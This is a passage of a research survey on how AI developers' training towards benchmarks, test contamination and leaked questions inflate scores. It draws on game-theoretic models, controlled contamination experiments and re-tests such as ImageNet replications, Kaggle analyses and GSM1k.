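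It is doubtful that AI companies dislike this kind of risk. A coin toss between weights of 80/20 and 20/80 is the same as a published 50/50 to a developer that cares only about its expected score, and in this model that developer would go on specialising. A company far behind the leader might even welcome the coin toss and bet everything on one outcome, since first place is worth so much more than fifth. The insurance motive seems more plausible for safety tests, where one conspicuous failure could hurt a company more than a good average would help it.

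### Drawing tasks from an unknown pool

Hidden weights are no help with tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask whether an evaluator can get a developer to work on those as well. Let f(θ) be the performance of model θ on task f, and μ(f) the task's importance to society, with the weights adding up to 1. The evaluator wants the model that maximises

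u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ),

summed over all F tasks that matter. It knows only some of these tasks. The developer also knows only some, and they may include tasks that the evaluator has missed, because AI companies have private tests of their own. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and the method by which it will choose tasks.
2. The developer sees both and builds a model.
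3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's payoff.

According to the first theorem, whenever a fixed set of published tasks leaves something out, there is some possible world in which the developer's best response is not the best model for society. The proof starts with any model that falls short of the top score on the published test. It then adds to the world one task, absent from the test, at which this model is so good that the advantage outweighs everything else. Society would prefer this model, but the developer has no reason to build it.

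The theorem shows that a bad case exists for every incomplete fixed test, not that every such test does harm. When half of the effort on bug repair carried over to maintenance, a fixed test of bug repair alone led to the best model for users. The proof also does not show how common or how harmful the bad cases are. The same construction produces a bad case for a random test too, if the extra task is one the developer does not expect.

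In the random version, the evaluator draws a single task from its pool after the developer has finished, and performance on that task is the score. The developer's best response is to maximise its average performance over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Call these beliefs π. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

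4B × TV(μ, π).

Here B is the largest difference the choice of model can make on any task. TV is the total variation distance, the share of probability one would have to move to turn π into μ. If the developer expects the test to reflect exactly what society needs, the loss is zero.

The guarantee is loose. In the bug-repair example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance the test will be on bug repair and a 40% chance it will be on maintenance, while users value the two equally. TV is then 0.1 and B is 100 points, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 40 points, but the actual loss is about 1.4.

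Random drawing does not broaden a developer's effort by itself. If the developer knew that the evaluator could test only bug repair, a random draw of tasks would lead to the same model as a published list. The benefit comes from the developer's uncertainty about the pool. A developer that believes there is a 25% chance of a maintenance task will put 10 of its 100 units into maintenance, and the users' average will be 63 instead of 50, even if the evaluator has no maintenance task to give. In that case, the benefit lasts only until the developer learns what is in the pool.

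### What repeated testing gives away

A score based on one task is too noisy to rank models, so evaluators want to use more. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and the developer learns which they were, it has seen m = kt of them after t rounds. Its beliefs then shift from what society needs towards what this evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

4B × m/(m + F).

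More tasks leak more information, but they also reduce the variance of the score, which is σ²/k if performance varies across tasks with a standard deviation of σ. For F = 400 tasks, 10 rounds and a σ of 20 points, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tasks revealed per round (k) | m/(m + F) | Bound on the loss | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10B | 20 points |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36B | 10 points |
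| 8 | 0.17 | 0.67B | 7 points |
| 32 | 0.44 | 1.78B | 3.5 points |

The loss can never exceed B, so the bound in the last row is uninformative. The bound is informative only while the developer has seen fewer than a third of F tasks, which here means 133. A tighter proof would replace the factor of 4 with 2, but the bound would still allow a loss of 0.89B at 32 tasks a round. At 4 tasks a round the bound is meaningful, but the standard error is 10 points, so the evaluator could hardly tell most competing models apart.

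The bound also depends on how firmly the developer believes, at the start, that the test will match society's needs. Truong and colleagues assume it believes this as firmly as if it had already seen F draws, which is how F enters the formula. If the belief were only a tenth as firm, 40 would replace 400, and revealing 4 tasks a round would give 0.5 instead of 0.09. Nobody has measured how firmly AI companies hold such beliefs.

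An evaluator can counteract the leakage by finding out what its test has missed, for example from user complaints or audits, and adding tasks to fill the gaps. What the developer has learned about the old pool then goes out of date. If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of its test in this way each round, Truong and colleagues suggest using

k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

tasks per round, which minimises the sum of the score's variance and a bound on the loss. Adding the two together treats them as equally bad, which is an arbitrary choice. Evaluators may also find it hard to keep ρ high. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks run by Stanford University, took in only about 20 new benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

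### A simulated developer

Truong and colleagues simulated the game using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They took the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions and fitted a statistical model that explains them by eight underlying skills. From this they made a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that draw on four of the skills. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

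The developer neglected the four missing skills no matter how many tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator instead drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible model. The benefit was smaller when the developer knew less.

Leakage did far less damage than the bound allows. With up to 32 tasks per round and up to 200 rounds, the plotted loss stayed below about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Totals for the worst settings, which went up to 64 tasks per round, imply an average loss of roughly 0.04. The rule for choosing k, the number of tasks per round, missed the best value in both runs. With ρ = 0.1, it recommended about 12, but the simulation did best with 34, though many other values were nearly as good. With ρ = 0.01, it recommended about 10, and the best value was 3. Both runs used σ = √2, although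 scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

The simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The simulated developer is a formula that always finds the best response. The researchers chose which skills the evaluator would overlook and which ones the developer would know about. All the tasks come from one multiple-choice exam, so the eight skills provide little evidence about long programming projects or dangerous capabilities.

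### Budgets and rivals

The developer in the bug-repair example had a fixed budget of 100 units of effort, and the simulated developer's budget was also fixed. In reality, a famous benchmark can attract investment that increases the developer's budget. With a weight of 75% on the tested task, a budget of 125 units would bring users back to an average of 71, the same as an undistorted budget of 100. With all the weight on the test, reaching that average would take 200 units.

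However, developers may spend the extra money trying to outrank each other. Chen and colleagues model several competing developers instead of one, each choosing how much to spend on training aimed at the benchmark. Suppose first place is worth 10, developer A's model is 2 points better than B's, and each additional point on the benchmark costs 1. B can take the lead by spending slightly more than 2. The two then keep outspending each other until overtaking A would cost B more than 10, and B gives up. Since A no longer needs the extra training, it cuts back on the next release, which gives B a reason to start again.

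No pair of spending levels in this example is stable, and Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games without a stable outcome. They also prove that any stable outcome that does exist ranks the models by underlying quality. The scores alone do not show which phase of the race the developers are in.

Chen and colleagues propose that the evaluator give every model the same amount of benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Because further training yields smaller gains, each additional point then costs the developer more. If the cost per point in the example rose from 1 to 6, overtaking A would cost B more than 12, and neither developer would do extra training for the benchmark. In a case study with open models from the Qwen2.5 family, after the evaluator's 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. The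 method requires access to train the models, which companies with closed models may refuse. The analysis also reduces quality to a single number, so it covers the order of the models but not whether developers neglect untested tasks.

### What developers can infer from scores

Developers can learn what a test rewards even when its questions are secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks over 40 monthly rounds. Each benchmark weights six capabilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. The companies never see the exact weights, but they start with a rough estimate and refine it whenever a score differs from what they expected.

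In Dave and colleagues' simulation, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which capabilities earned more credit under the hidden weights. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they created part of the gap themselves by giving the benchmarks different priorities from the consumers. Still, the results suggest that hiding a badly chosen set of weights may produce a worse measure than publishing a good set.

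### Whose interests the evaluator serves

Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator shares society's goal, but real evaluators need money, and some get it from the companies they test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats control over a benchmark as market power. In its model, a developer can change how much a task counts by lobbying the benchmark's designers, and the return on lobbying grows with the stakes attached to the score. The model predicts too few independent benchmarks and too many that favor the companies behind them.

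Secrecy makes this kind of influence harder to detect. An evaluator that sold consulting services to a company whose model is good at maintenance tasks could draw those tasks more often than their importance warrants, and outsiders would see only the scores. In their earlier case for hidden questions, Truong and colleagues raise the same concern about private evaluators that sell access or advice, which is one reason they want the design of a test to be public. Publishing the list of topics and their weights would let outsiders check for bias, and by Lazear's reasoning it might also get developers to work on the expensive topics. However, the evaluator could no longer lead developers to expect tasks it does not have.

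## Experiments that train models towards a test

The economic models assume that a developer can raise a test score by more than it raises a model's usefulness. Researchers have checked whether this holds for language models by deliberately preparing some for a test and comparing them with unprepared models. Some researchers trained models on the kind of task in the test, some chose pretraining text that resembled the test, and some put the test questions into the training data.

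### The same practice for older and newer models

Newer language models tend to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how much of that lead comes from practice at the test's kind of task. The researchers tested 56 open base models, which have been pretrained but not yet made into assistants, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The researchers used November 2023 as the dividing date between older and newer models. Developers' reports from about then begin to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

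To compare models at equal computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computing power used in pretraining. The point on the log scale below which models only guess is c, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

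The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was close to zero on both tests. Many older models had gained a lot, including some that went from guessing to double-digit improvements, while the newer ones had gained little. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already had such practice.

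Models from 2024 differ from those of 2022 in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with older models only. They trained copies of these models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones, and training both groups further on this material removed the lead. A simple classifier given only a model's computing power and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones with 74% accuracy. After the older models were trained on the practice material, accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than chance.

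The controlled experiment shows that practice can cause a lead of this size. It is still an inference that practice caused the real newer models' lead, because most of their developers have not published their training data. The inference also assumes that practice helps only up to a point. If more practice always helped, the newer models would have moved ahead again when every model got the same extra amount.

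The finding of no remaining lead is also more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. The standard error of the estimated remaining lead was 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K, so a real lead of 6 points on GSM8K could have gone undetected.

### Better test-takers or better models

Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the format of the questions. MMLU normally lists four lettered answers, and the model picks a letter. A cloze evaluation leaves out the list and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. With cloze evaluation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no significant lead for newer models on MMLU, or on ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which normally use that format. When they rewrote those two tests with lettered answers, newer models led by roughly as much as on standard MMLU.

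Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

The GSM8K result is harder to call inflation. A model trained on 600,000 maths problems may well learn some mathematics, and the developers of newer models may have trained theirs the same way. Giving models the same practice removes a lead whether it came from test-taking habits or from learning mathematics. Telling the two apart would require testing the models on mathematics unlike the practice problems.

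The researchers reused the same practice material on five harder benchmarks, with mixed results. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test. On BBH, another reasoning test, it fell by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. But it fell by only a third on the hardest problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and by 19%, to 2.4 points, on MMLU-Pro. Part of the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro was again due to format, since its questions offer ten answers and the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from each question, the lead was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Newer models may still have a real advantage, but it looks much smaller than the original scores suggested.

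GPQA restricts access to its questions to keep them out of training data, but this could not stop models from scoring higher after practice on other multiple-choice questions.

Equal practice also changed how the 56 models ranked. A model moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

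### Whether benchmarks then agree

If unequal practice distorts scores, giving every model the same practice should make benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ranked the models on each test.

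They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered an average of 12% of model pairs differently, down from 24%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

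After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models' scores on that factor rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes differences caused by unequal exposure to the tasks. But it could also remove differences that matter to users. If one developer has worked hard on medicine, its model loses that advantage when the evaluator fine-tunes all its rivals on medicine. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model should look at the scores after fine-tuning, but one that will use the model as it comes needs the scores from before. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both.

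The researchers also ranked the models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on documents written after the models' release. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). For models already trained as assistants, the agreement was only 0.51.

Train-before-test requires practice questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. This method also brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks closer together.

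### Choosing pretraining text that resembles the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test much earlier, by filtering the web text used in pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces a method for doing this openly, called benchmark-targeted ranking:

1. Software converts the benchmarks' practice questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
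2. Each question ranks the documents by similarity, and a document's score depends on the best rank it gets from any question.
3. A small classifier learns to predict these scores and applies them to the whole collection.
4. The developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text.

The researchers trained more than 500 models and targeted ten standard benchmarks. Models trained on the selected text reached a given average score on these benchmarks with 35–55% of the computing power needed with the best existing filters. The gain did not depend on leaked questions, since targeting the practice questions worked as well as targeting the test questions, and removing overlaps with the test made almost no difference.

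The targeted model did worse than a standard one on tests it wasn't designed for. With 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, it averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks it was designed to improve on, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on text from a standard filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model averaged 44.2% and the standard one 46.3%. The comparison may be a little unfair to the targeted model, because the standard filter's creators had also used benchmark results to refine the filter, and the 39 benchmarks come from their own test suite.

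Aiming at a single benchmark had much larger side effects. The table shows scores for smaller training runs, with the targeted benchmark in the left-hand column:

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
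| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Selecting training text for HellaSwag instead of all ten benchmarks raised the model's HellaSwag score by 1.6 points but lowered its MMLU score by 20 points, to near the 25% it would get by guessing. This is the trade-off in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, with a fixed amount of text instead of effort. Gains also carried over between some tasks, as text chosen for ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, improved scores on other knowledge tests.

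Targeting many benchmarks reduces the harm. A model trained on text selected for the 39 other benchmarks scored 65.0% on the original ten, slightly better than a model trained with the standard filter. Scores on untargeted benchmarks did not change until about five benchmarks were targeted, then rose steadily as more were added. The best filter also became less strict as models grew, from keeping the top 3% of text for small training runs to keeping the top 30% for much larger ones. The side effects might therefore be milder in the largest models, though the experiments did not include models that large.

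*OPUS* (2026) applies a similar idea throughout pretraining. It gathers a small sample of web text that closely resembles benchmark questions, and at each step favours the training data that would change the model in the same direction as training on that sample would.

### Leaked questions at known doses

For contamination, researchers can set the dose exactly by deciding how many copies of each test question to put into the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into ordinary web text. Each model saw some questions 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 of them never, so the researchers could compare scores within one model. They trained with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount that an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of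 computing power. The models' accuracy was as follows:

| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 57% | 82% |
| 32 | 81% | 92% |
| 144 | 96% | 95% |

The larger model gained 16 points from four copies, while the smaller one gained 6. Larger models memorise more from the same exposure.

It takes more copies of a test to make a model reproduce a whole solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which requires a model to write out an answer instead of choosing one. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers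 in them. However, these models were too small to solve competition problems and scored almost zero without contamination, so they had little mathematical ability to help them generalise from the copies.

The evaluation protocol also affected how much contamination helped. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution.

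Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the text of the reference solutions. With a single copy, almost all the models did better than the researchers estimated unlimited computing power could achieve on clean text, though that estimate extrapolates a long way from small models. Still, one copy clearly improved prediction while leaving accuracy unchanged, so a score based on predicting text can be far more sensitive to leaks than one based on correct answers.

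Exact copies of test questions are the easiest kind of leak to find and remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on questions that had the same content as test questions but different wording. Scores rose on the matching test questions and on other questions from the same benchmark that had no equivalents in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that only shared a topic with the test gave no such gain. In realistic amounts, reworded questions could raise scores on the benchmark questions without equivalents as much as exact copies did, or more.

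This is a problem for evaluators who publish half of a benchmark and keep the other half secret. If developers train on rewordings of the public half, scores on the secret half may also rise, and evaluators could mistake this for a general improvement.

### How much later training erases

A model that reads leaked test questions early in training may lose most of the benefit by the end. Bordt and colleagues exposed a small model to test questions and then continued training it on new text. After about another 100 tokens per parameter, even questions it had seen 144 times no longer gave it a measurable advantage. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained.

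They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Larger models needed more text to forget, roughly in proportion to their size.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on about seven times as much text per parameter as the models in the table. Including four copies of a question in the training text inflated the model's accuracy on such questions by about 1 point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the similar-sized model in the table. Developers now routinely train on even more text, so a few copies of a benchmark in an early web crawl probably matter little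 on their own.

A leak that no longer affects a model's score can affect it again after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two tests, GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), into the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens of additional pretraining. They used four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained a clean version of each for comparison. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage. When both versions were then trained on the benchmarks' official practice questions, which contained no leaks, the contaminated models moved ahead again, in nearly every case by more than 2 points and in one by 4.

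These gaps are small. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so a 2-point gap in a single model could easily be chance. Nearly all the comparisons went in the same direction, which is more convincing. Larger leaks may have different effects. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when models had seen more than ten copies of the MATH test, fine-tuning made them worse at predicting the leaked solutions.

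When a developer keeps training the same model from release to release, the timing of leaks matters more than the number of releases. Suppose each month's data contains a new leak that adds 17 points at first, and a month of further training erases 87% of any accumulated excess. The excess at release levels off at about 2.5 points if the leak comes at the start of each month, and at nearly 20 points if it comes just before each release.

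The effects of real leaks might fade more slowly than that. Bordt and colleagues found that models retained questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, and a popular benchmark that appears in every new web crawl would be spread in much the same way. Leaks in the last stages of training have the least time to fade, and this is also when developers use the most benchmark-like questions and answers.

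### Reinforcement learning on tasks like the test

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, although its tasks now resemble tests more than those of any other stage of training. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. The contaminated models' advantage grew only on the leaked tests after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it also grew, by a smaller amount, on two tests that had not leaked, GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) and HumanEval (another set of Python exercises). More of the gain carried over to these tests in the larger models.

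The result is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning, since some of what the models learned from the leaked questions became useful on other questions. But both clean tests closely resemble the leaked ones. The experiment also gave contaminated and clean models the same reinforcement learning before comparing them, so it did not measure how much practice on benchmark-like tasks improves a model at different work.

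For agents, such an experiment would have to train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark and then test it on jobs of another kind. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents. The paper compares every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. This check is more thorough than a search for matching text, which would miss reworded tasks. However, a training set can pass it and still be excellent practice for Terminal-Bench.

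In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the models trained on. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so the experiments cannot show how often developers train towards tests or how strongly. Detection methods are of limited help. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors work poorly on questions that a model saw during reinforcement learning. The paper's own method did better, but the researchers tested it on models that they had contaminated themselves. The method also looks for leaked questions, so it can miss a developer that trains on thousands of similar tasks without using any questions from the test.

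## Re-testing models on fresh questions of the same kind

Outsiders who cannot see a commercial model's training data can still check its scores for inflation. They write new questions the same way the original test questions were written, run existing models on both sets, and compare the models' scores and rankings. A model that has learned the subject should score about the same on both sets, but a model should score worse on the new questions if it memorised the old ones or if its developer chose it because it got lucky on them.

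### Why scores can fall without overfitting

Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on the new ones. Let A be its true accuracy on all the questions that the old recipe could have produced, and B its true accuracy on all those that the new recipe could have produced. Then

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score).

The first bracket is overfitting to the old questions, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two recipes, and the third is chance in which new questions were drawn. A large enough new test makes the third bracket negligible, but nobody can observe A or B directly, so the 8 points could come from overfitting, harder questions or both.

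This breakdown comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), whose approach later re-tests have followed. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on both datasets for almost ten years.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures closely. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same database, and two of the researchers labelled them according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out the images that matched each label. They kept 10,000, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about 1 point.

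Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. A smaller study a year earlier, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4 to 10 points.

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new images. On CIFAR-10 the best model stayed first, and the older methods stayed at the bottom. On ImageNet the top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test and both scored 72.2% on the new one. Newer models also lost less accuracy than older ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old images, newer models should have lost more.

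A simple model of difficulty explains this pattern. Suppose a model has skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Recht and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much as the old ones, every model moves down by the same amount on the scale of z. In percentage points, however, a model near 100% loses much less than one in the middle. The published scores fit this well:

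| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Fall in points | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (2018) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best model (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
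| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, slightly harder images account for the whole pattern. On ImageNet, the best model lost a little more in z than AlexNet did. If both had lost the same amount, the best model would have scored about 73.7% instead of 72.2%. That 1.5-point gap could come from overfitting or from greater variation in difficulty among the new images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would miss any overfitting that affected every model about equally.

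Small choices in building a test can change its difficulty this much. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it matched its label. They then built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. Models scored 2 points higher on the images with the highest selection frequencies than on the original ImageNet, compared with 12 points lower on the main new set, even though all the images had correct labels.

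The main new set was meant to match the original in selection frequency but did not quite match it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain the mistake with an analogy to coins. Suppose someone flips each coin in a pile of double-headed coins and a pile of fair coins ten times, then "matches" the piles by keeping only the fair coins that came up heads every time. The two groups have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only about half the time on later flips. Similarly, about ten workers judged each candidate image, and some images from the lower-quality Flickr pool got good marks by luck. Here the regressional variant of Goodhart's law affected the people who built the test.

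In the paper's simplified model, if n workers judge each image, a fraction n/(n + a) of the new set matches the original set in quality, and the rest matches the raw pool. The constant a depends on how much the images vary. With ten workers and the illustrative value a = 4, 29% of the images would have the raw pool's lower quality.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for this gap, they could not explain 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the original 11.7-point fall. Overfitting or any other difference between the two sets might account for some of that remainder.

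### Kaggle competitions

An evaluator can avoid the problem of matching difficulty by collecting all the questions at once and setting some aside at random. Kaggle does this in its machine-learning competitions. Participants see their scores on the public part of the test set during the competition, and Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part at the end. Because the split is random, the two parts have no systematic difference in difficulty, so any systematic gap between the two scores is overfitting.

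People had long expected this gap to be large. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was typically less than 1 point too high. One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions for a public set of only 3,171 recordings, and its top submissions did, if anything, slightly better on the private set.

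Some overfitting did occur, but the effects were too small to matter much. In many contests, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, most clearly among the top submissions and least clearly among teams' first attempts. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had much larger average gaps than the rest, but one of these did not have a properly random split, and the others had very small test sets or data from only a few people, such as a test set with recordings from seven people.

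Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because, when thousands of submissions have nearly the same score, luck alone can move one by many places. They do conclude that overfitting had not invalidated the contests' results as a guide to which submissions were among the best.

They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting, which is 20 times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Smaller-scale tuning can do harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which reanalysed automated searches for good model settings, found some harm in about 40% of runs. Scoring each candidate on many different splits of the data, instead of one, greatly reduced the problem.

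Kaggle's participants did not have the answers to either part of the test. The image classifiers date from a time when researchers trained on a standard set of photographs separate from the test. So these studies provide good evidence that adaptive reuse of a large test does limited damage, but little evidence about contamination in models that train on much of the web.

### GSM1k

For language models, the best-known re-test is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school maths problems modelled on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write the problems without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000, and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. Other people then solved every problem independently, and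 the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed.

They checked in three ways that the new problems were not harder:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. People solved 4.07 on average from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
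- They tested two models whose training predated GSM8K, and found almost no difference between the sets.

The last check is especially useful because a model cannot have overfitted to a test that did not exist when it was trained. But these old models solved so few problems of either kind that the check could hardly have revealed a difference.

The largest fall among the 63 models was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which went from 43.7% to 35.7%. The Phi and Mistral families fell for almost every size and version. The leading models of the time barely fell, and some did slightly better on the new problems. A few results, with each model's rank among the 63, show how the order changed:

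| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Rank on GSM8K | Rank on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 10 | 12 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | 12 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 25 | 28 |

The same seven models led both tests. Lower in the rankings, the changes were big enough to mislead a buyer. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, scored about 2 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on the old problems but 7 points lower on the new ones.

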